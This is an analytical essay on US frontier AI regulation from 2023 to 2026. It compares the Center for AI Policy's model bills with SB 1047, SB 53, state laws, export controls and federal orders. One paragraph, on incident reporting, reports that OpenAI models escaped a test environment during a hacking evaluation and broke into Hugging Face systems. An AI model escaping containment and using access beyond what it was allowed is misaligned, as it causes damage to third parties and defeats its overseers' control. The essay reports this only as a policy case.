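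Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read in his career. He objected especially to its rules on oversight of the agency. When Congress strikes down an agency's rule, the agency may not reissue one that is "substantially the same". CAIP's bill would have treated a rule as different if at least one important threshold or consequence changed by 20%. If Congress rejected a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the agency could reissue it at 1.2 × 10²⁵, a small change given that training runs differ by factors of ten or more. Mowshowitz agreed on this point and wanted the provision removed.

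Overall, he thought the bill was serious and thoughtful but probably demanded too much too soon. A political professional he consulted called it "a very good v1" but would have put the work inside an existing agency. Another reader, Jules Robins, thought the scheme relied heavily on officials who believed in its purpose. Robins's point seems the most important, because much of the bill consists of powers that a hostile or indifferent administrator could decline to use.

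### The Senate roadmap

Five weeks after CAIP's announcement, the Senate's bipartisan AI working group of Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young published its own plan. The 31-page roadmap followed nine "AI Insight Forums" held in the autumn of 2023, according to Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*. It did not propose or even contemplate a comprehensive AI law, as Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) pointed out in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*.

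Green-Lowe harshly criticized the roadmap in the Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), saying that it "has no destination" and that a year of listening sessions had produced no draft legislation. He contrasted it with CAIP's bill, which he said would create an office to collect information about dangerous capabilities and "prepare to intervene as necessary". That description understates the bill, which includes four kinds of permit and long prison sentences. But his complaint about the Senate was reasonable, since the group left individual committees to turn its proposals into law.

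Many others disliked the roadmap, often for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute objected that leaders of the richest AI companies had featured prominently in the closed meetings that led to it. Kraus was much more neutral than Green-Lowe in his signed 2025 newsletter, noting only that the group had published a roadmap.

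### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 got much further than CAIP's bill. The California Assembly passed it 49 to 15, as Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Senate then sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom.

According to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), SB 1047 applied only to "covered models", a category based on a computing threshold that would change over time. Until 2027, the category included only models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A modified version of a covered model counted only if the modification itself used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. These cost tests would have excluded the thousands of small Llama variants that CAIP's critics had worried about in 2023.

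SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a covered model, setting out how they would test for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), the protocol also had to state when the developer would fully shut the model down, and the developer had to file it with California's attorney general. The developer needed the technical ability to do this shutdown only for copies under its own control, so a company that had published its weights would not have had to shut down copies that others had downloaded.

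The developer had to take reasonable care and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it made these judgments itself, without needing official approval beforehand. The attorney general could later sue for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, or 30% for a further violation. Oddly, this meant a developer who trained an equally dangerous model for less would face a smaller penalty.

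Amendments in August 2024 had moved the bill further from CAIP's approach. An earlier version would have created a state division to oversee developers' compliance, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The amendments dropped the division but kept a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance, set thresholds and regulate audits, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*. The amendments also limited most civil actions to violations that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a company ignored its own protocol but no such harm or threat resulted, the attorney general could still have sought a court order but would have had trouble getting a penalty.

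Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presented the changes as a response to concerns from industry, academia and the open-source community. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a CAIS affiliate that co-sponsored the bill. He therefore had an interest in showing that the bill was moderate, but the text supports him on this point.

| | Executive Order 14110 | CAIP's 2024 model bill | SB 1047 as passed |
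|---|---|---|---|
| Initial scope | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | 10²⁴ operations for monitoring; dangerous or frontier capabilities for permits | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million |
| Developer's main duty | Report plans, security and test results | Obtain permits | Write, file and follow a safety protocol |
| Power to stop a release | None in the reporting rule | The agency can refuse a permit | The attorney general can ask a court for an order |
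| Liability for harm | No new rule | Strict, joint and several, with suits by victims | Suits by the attorney general |
| Shutdown | No general power in the reporting rule | The president can halt development in an emergency | The developer must be able to shut down its own copies |

Like CAIP's programme, SB 1047 focused on catastrophe, used a compute threshold and required written precautions. It lacked the programme's two central parts, government approval and strict liability.

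CAIP supported the bill anyway. On 3 September it joined Public Citizen and three other groups in a letter urging Newsom to sign. The Center for AI Policy's *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (2024) summarized the letter and repeated a description of the bill as "remarkably light-touch". It responded to the worry about startups by citing the $100 million cost threshold, which was a strong answer at the time, and argued that the shutdown requirement would not deter open-source work.

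### Newsom's veto and CAIP's reply

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the end of September. In his veto message, reprinted with comments in thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, and that it could hold back useful innovation.

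His point about size has held up fairly well, since Anthropic later disclosed that some of its frontier models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, so cheaper models would have remained outside the law. This is a better argument for widening the bill than for rejecting it. Biden's order had already shown one way to widen it by setting a much lower threshold for biological models. The objection about high-risk settings is weaker, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous wherever a company first deploys it, particularly if criminals can steal or download it.

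Newsom did sign narrower AI bills, including one that requires companies to disclose information about their training data and another on watermarks for AI-generated content (Friedland, 2024, *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation, SB 1047*). Friedland also reports that OpenAI had raised concerns about innovation and wanted to leave AI regulation to the federal government. CAIP preferred federal law too, but was unwilling to give up a state law while Congress was not close to passing anything comparable.

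The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024) accused Newsom of putting corporate interests ahead of public safety. It said that 77% of Californians had supported SB 1047 and that no other bill on his desk had meaningfully addressed catastrophic risks. Green-Lowe added that the bill's authors had already amended it several times to meet objections, and that OpenAI could not rule out catastrophic harm from its newest model, o1-preview. These points support having some law on catastrophic risk, but they do not answer Newsom's argument that SB 1047 covered the wrong models. CAIP asked him to work with legislators on a similar measure. The following year, the legislature passed SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called a weaker sequel.

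Kraus's opinion of SB 1047 is unknown. None of the ten items on his Center for AI Policy staff page is about the bill, and the final issue of his newsletter, which reviews only Congress's record, does not mention it. The newsletter ran throughout 2024, so earlier issues may have covered the bill. On 22 October, about three weeks after the veto, Kraus released a 44-minute podcast interview with Michael K. Cohen that covered the bill among other topics.

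## 2025 and 2026: The revoked order, the unfinished bills and the laws that passed

### Six questions for a new president

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The reporting rule for large training runs depended on that order, so the Commerce Department no longer had instructions to collect companies' plans and test results.

Four days later CAIP published a short commentary, *Biden's Final AI Flurry Raises Important Questions for President Trump to Answer* (2025). The staff page credits it to Kraus, though the piece has no byline and ends in CAIP's voice. Much of it is a timeline. Commerce greatly expanded its export controls on AI chips on 13 January, and on 15 January it closed loopholes that had let chips pass from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to Huawei. Biden signed an order on data centres on 14 January and one on cybersecurity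 on 16 January. After revoking the 2023 order, Trump announced OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project on 21 January. On 23 January he signed his own first AI order, which made American "global AI dominance" official policy and gave his staff until 22 July to write an action plan.

Trump had not yet changed or revoked any of Biden's final-week measures. The piece explained that many of them served aims the two presidents shared, such as competing with China, and that the chip rules were too complex to rewrite quickly. Both reasons were plausible, but four days of inaction needed little explanation. In May, Commerce announced that it would rescind the chip rule of 13 January despite its complexity.

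The piece closed with six questions for the administration:

- How much money should the Bureau of Industry and Security get to enforce export controls and stop chip smuggling?
- What security standards would protect frontier data centres and trade secrets from spies and hackers?
- Which criteria, such as the results of capability tests, should decide whether a company may export the weights of a closed model?
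- How should cloud companies respond to foreign customers who want to train large models?
- What should the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) do next to make AI more reliable?
- Are large AI developers building critical infrastructure, and if so, who will make sure they report cyber incidents promptly?

None of these proposes licensing or liability. Most are actions the executive branch could take with powers it already had, which is sensible in a piece addressed to a new president. CAIP kept its larger programme, and the model bill it published three months later included both licensing and liability.

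In December 2025 the administration decided to let Nvidia export its powerful H200 chips to China, a decision Kraus discussed on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast. Some in Congress wanted tighter rules, and by July 2026 three bills on chip exports to China were reportedly set to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to the AI newsletter Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

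The question about exporting models proved the most farsighted. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that Commerce had ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hendrix reported in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (2026) that the directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and that the company complied by disabling both models for every customer. Commerce lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks. In *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became a National Security Liability* (2026), Lee, Ramsden and Loring observed that the government had treated access to a model's capabilities, not just to chips, as a matter of national security. The 2025 piece had asked which test results should trigger such a decision. A company that knows the answer in advance can run the tests before release and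 avoid withdrawing a model that customers already use.

The question about incident reporting also became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of the test environment during an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to European regulators. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasted this with recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. A less forthcoming company might have kept a similar incident quiet.

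### The 2025 model bill

On 29 April, CAIP released the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which still required permits. Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would need independent auditors to confirm that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025).

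The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) lists the same main policies as its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024): permitting, hardware monitoring, civil liability reform, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The difference is that permitting is now "based on independent private audits".

Under the 2024 bill, a new agency would have needed enough experts to judge every application itself. Private audits ease that problem, which was one of the bill's worst, but they create a conflict of interest if developers choose and pay their auditors, because a developer can look for a lenient one. The federal office would therefore still need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit.

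In its announcement, CAIP mentions permits only for deployment, whereas the 2024 bill also required them for hardware, training and possession of weights. Waiting until deployment lets auditors test a finished model, but a model can do harm before its release. The Hugging Face incident began in an internal test, which a deployment permit would not normally cover. The 2025 bill's security standards for data centres might have helped, although CAIP described them as a way to prevent unauthorised access, and the danger in this incident came from inside.

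The bill exempted developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. This strongly answered the complaint that CAIP would crush startups, but it may have exempted too much. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. If the $1 billion applied to each model, the bill would have missed models well above that threshold. If it applied to a developer's total training spending, the largest companies would have been covered whatever any single model cost. The announcement refers to developers, not models, which fits the second reading better.

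On liability, CAIP said the bill would articulate "a standard of care" and establish clear frameworks for damages. A standard of care is a concept from negligence law, and CAIP had doubted in 2023 that such standards could keep up with AI. The announcement does not mention strict liability. CAIP may have softened its position or only chosen milder language for a press release.

### The last newsletter

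CAIP closed within about two months of releasing the bill. Kraus announced the closure in the final numbered issue of *AI Policy Weekly*, attributing it to a lack of funding and expressing some hope that new donations would revive the organisation. In CAIP's last normal week, his colleague Claudia Wilson had finished estimating what the model bill would cost government and industry. CAIP had long argued that Congress would want legislative text ready when a crisis came, and it had prepared the text, an explainer and the cost estimate before it ran out of money to promote them.

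Since December 2023, according to the issue's review, Congress had passed two annual defence acts with some AI programmes, funding for AI at the Department of Defense, and laws to speed up the building of nuclear plants and chip factories. It had also created an advisory committee on autonomous flight and passed both the law that threatened TikTok with a ban and the Take It Down Act, which restricts the spread of non-consensual intimate images. None of these measures regulates how companies build or release frontier models. Little changed in the rest of 2025, since in December Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only the Take It Down Act as enacted.

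Kraus then listed eight bipartisan bills that CAIP had endorsed and Congress had not passed. Only the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have created federal oversight of frontier models, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The others had narrower purposes:

- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers who report security flaws, legal violations or unaddressed dangers.
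- The VET AI Act would support standards for outside assessments of AI systems.
- The Secure AI Act would improve how the government tracks AI security incidents.
- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export.
- The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.
- A public health bill would direct the health secretary to address biological threats from the misuse of AI.
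- The CREATE AI Act would give more people access to computing power for AI.

Several of these bills continue requests in the 2023 essay. For example, location checks would support the chip registry, and standards for outside assessment would help a licensor decide what to believe. But as Kraus describes them, none of the eight deals with liability for harm to the public, and seven would not let any official stop a release. CAIP could only endorse bills that members of Congress had introduced, so the list is not a new statement of its top priorities. CAIP kept permits and liability in its own model bill, which Kraus describes just below the list.

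The newsletter also makes a better case for watching chips than the 2023 essay did. Kraus points out that in 2012 researchers trained one of the world's best models on two chips, while leading models now use tens of thousands. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue had grown about twelvefold in just over three years, to $39.1 billion. He adds that engineers use computing power to run experiments that lead to more efficient training. This partly answers the objection that efficiency makes chip controls useless, because a company with many chips can discover the next improvement sooner even if each training run needs less computing power.

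### Kraus at Lawfare

Kraus wrote in the last issue that he hoped to keep publishing similar analyses in a personal capacity. His signed work at Lawfare was mostly on other subjects. On 5 December 2025, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to Arroyo's *The Week That Was* (2025), a weekly summary of Lawfare's articles, Kraus found the book persuasively written but thought its argument depended on negative answers to three open questions about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

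The review is more cautious than the book but compatible with CAIP's programme. Someone can doubt that disaster is certain and still want a licensing agency, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The review is relevant to how strict the rules should be. A ban would make more sense than permits if extinction were nearly certain, while the case for funding tests is stronger if the questions are open and tests might settle them.

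His closest known return to legislation was the December 2025 episode of *Scaling Laws* with Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier. They discussed Trump's new executive order against state AI laws and the split between Silicon Valley Republicans and the president's populist supporters. Lawfare's summary lists the topics without attributing positions to the speakers. In another episode the next month, Kraus led a conversation with the same two colleagues about the "constitution" Anthropic wrote to guide its model Claude (Kraus, Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

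In July 2026 Lawfare published Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. Kraus had joined the Center for AI Safety by then, but the review does not represent the center's views, according to an editor's note. He rejects a Google engineer's complaint that nobody explains how military AI will save lives, arguing that the technology can spot civilians whom people miss. But he accepts that its overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, because faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes.

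The review does not discuss frontier legislation, but it is somewhat relevant to voluntary commitments. After its employees protested in 2018, Google left Maven, and Microsoft and Amazon willingly took its place. Google also promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped the promise less than seven years later. When Anthropic later resisted the Pentagon's push for wider use of its models, other companies, including Google, were more willing to agree. Kraus expects military AI to keep growing, "especially if the relevant laws remain permissive." His examples support what Larsen argued for CAIP in 2023, that one company's restraint does little if its competitors are free to ignore it. Kraus does not propose a law.

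### The five provisions in December 2026

The five provisions that CAIP endorsed in 2023 are a useful benchmark for how far American law has moved. Most of the measures below came after CAIP had closed, and any resemblance to its proposals is not evidence that Kraus or CAIP influenced them.

| Provision CAIP endorsed in 2023 | Position in December 2026 | Compared with CAIP's proposal |
|---|---|---|
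| Licences | Voluntary federal review before release | Much weaker: no law requires approval |
| Safety practices | Published frameworks in California; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 | Partly met: companies largely set their own standards |
| Monitoring body | Incident reports to California; a federal centre for AI standards | Weaker: companies report incidents, not chip holdings |
| Liability | California rules out one defence | Much weaker: victims generally still have to prove fault |
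| Limits on spread | Export controls on chips and, briefly, on two models | Looser on chip sales to China, stricter for a time on models |

States made the most progress on safety practices. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. Developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. According to MultiState (2025), the law defines a catastrophe as harm to 50 or more people or $1 billion in damage, and only developers with revenue above $500 million have to write the detailed frameworks. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it's a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could build a frontier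 model and avoid that duty.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker*. Eight days earlier, Transformer had reported that she wanted to replace the bill's entire text with SB 53's language. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

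Illinois went further with SB 315, which adds outside audits to the transparency rules. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, as Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the annual audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety policies, so a company with a weak policy could pass by following it. CAIP's 2025 bill would have had auditors decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

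Federal law could preempt all three laws. In 2025, 99 senators voted against a moratorium on state AI regulation, as Jackson noted in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), and a second attempt in Congress failed later that year. Trump then signed the order that Kraus discussed on the podcast. According to Arroyo, the order directed officials to draft a recommendation for a federal framework that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the state laws stand unless Congress preempts them or a court strikes them down.

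Federal review before release remains formally voluntary. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a 30-day window for the government to examine certain frontier models before release, according to Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules*. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *License to model* (2026), called the review "not-so 'voluntary'" because the government could immediately impose export controls. Anthropic received its directive ten days after the order.

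In practice, the government had gained some power to stop a frontier model, which Biden's reporting rule never gave it. But this power is a crude substitute for a licence. CAIP's 2024 bill included scoring criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, whereas Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court. People who feared that a licensing agency would act arbitrarily have at least as much reason to worry about this arrangement.

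Two proposals in Congress would replace it with firmer requirements. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. It is the closest of the recent federal bills to the senators' 2023 framework, and it has not become law.

The other is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. It would require transparency reports from developers with more than $500 million in revenue and override state frontier safety laws for three years. It would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, a basis in law and $100 million a year. The centre would license private auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire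 one for regular audits. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far, but reported that safety advocates disagreed about whether it was good enough.

The draft would license auditors rather than models. This resembles the private audits in CAIP's 2025 bill, but the idea is older than CAIP. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed government-licensed private regulators for AI in 2019. According to Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech*, the White House was reportedly considering another version in mid-2026, modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. For someone who shares CAIP's worries, the preemption clause makes the Obernolte-Trahan draft risky. The draft would extend audits nationwide but stop states from passing anything stronger for three years, during which models may change a great deal.

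Liability law has changed least. California's AB 316, which Newsom signed in October 2025, bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, a defence that CAIP's 2024 bill would have restricted. In an article that Arroyo summarised, Maarten Herbosch argued that existing negligence and product liability law can handle the new harms that AI agents cause. That may be true when an agent loses a customer's money, because a court can compare the product with others on the market. The argument is less convincing for a catastrophe, for which there would be few precedents and perhaps no company able to pay the damages.
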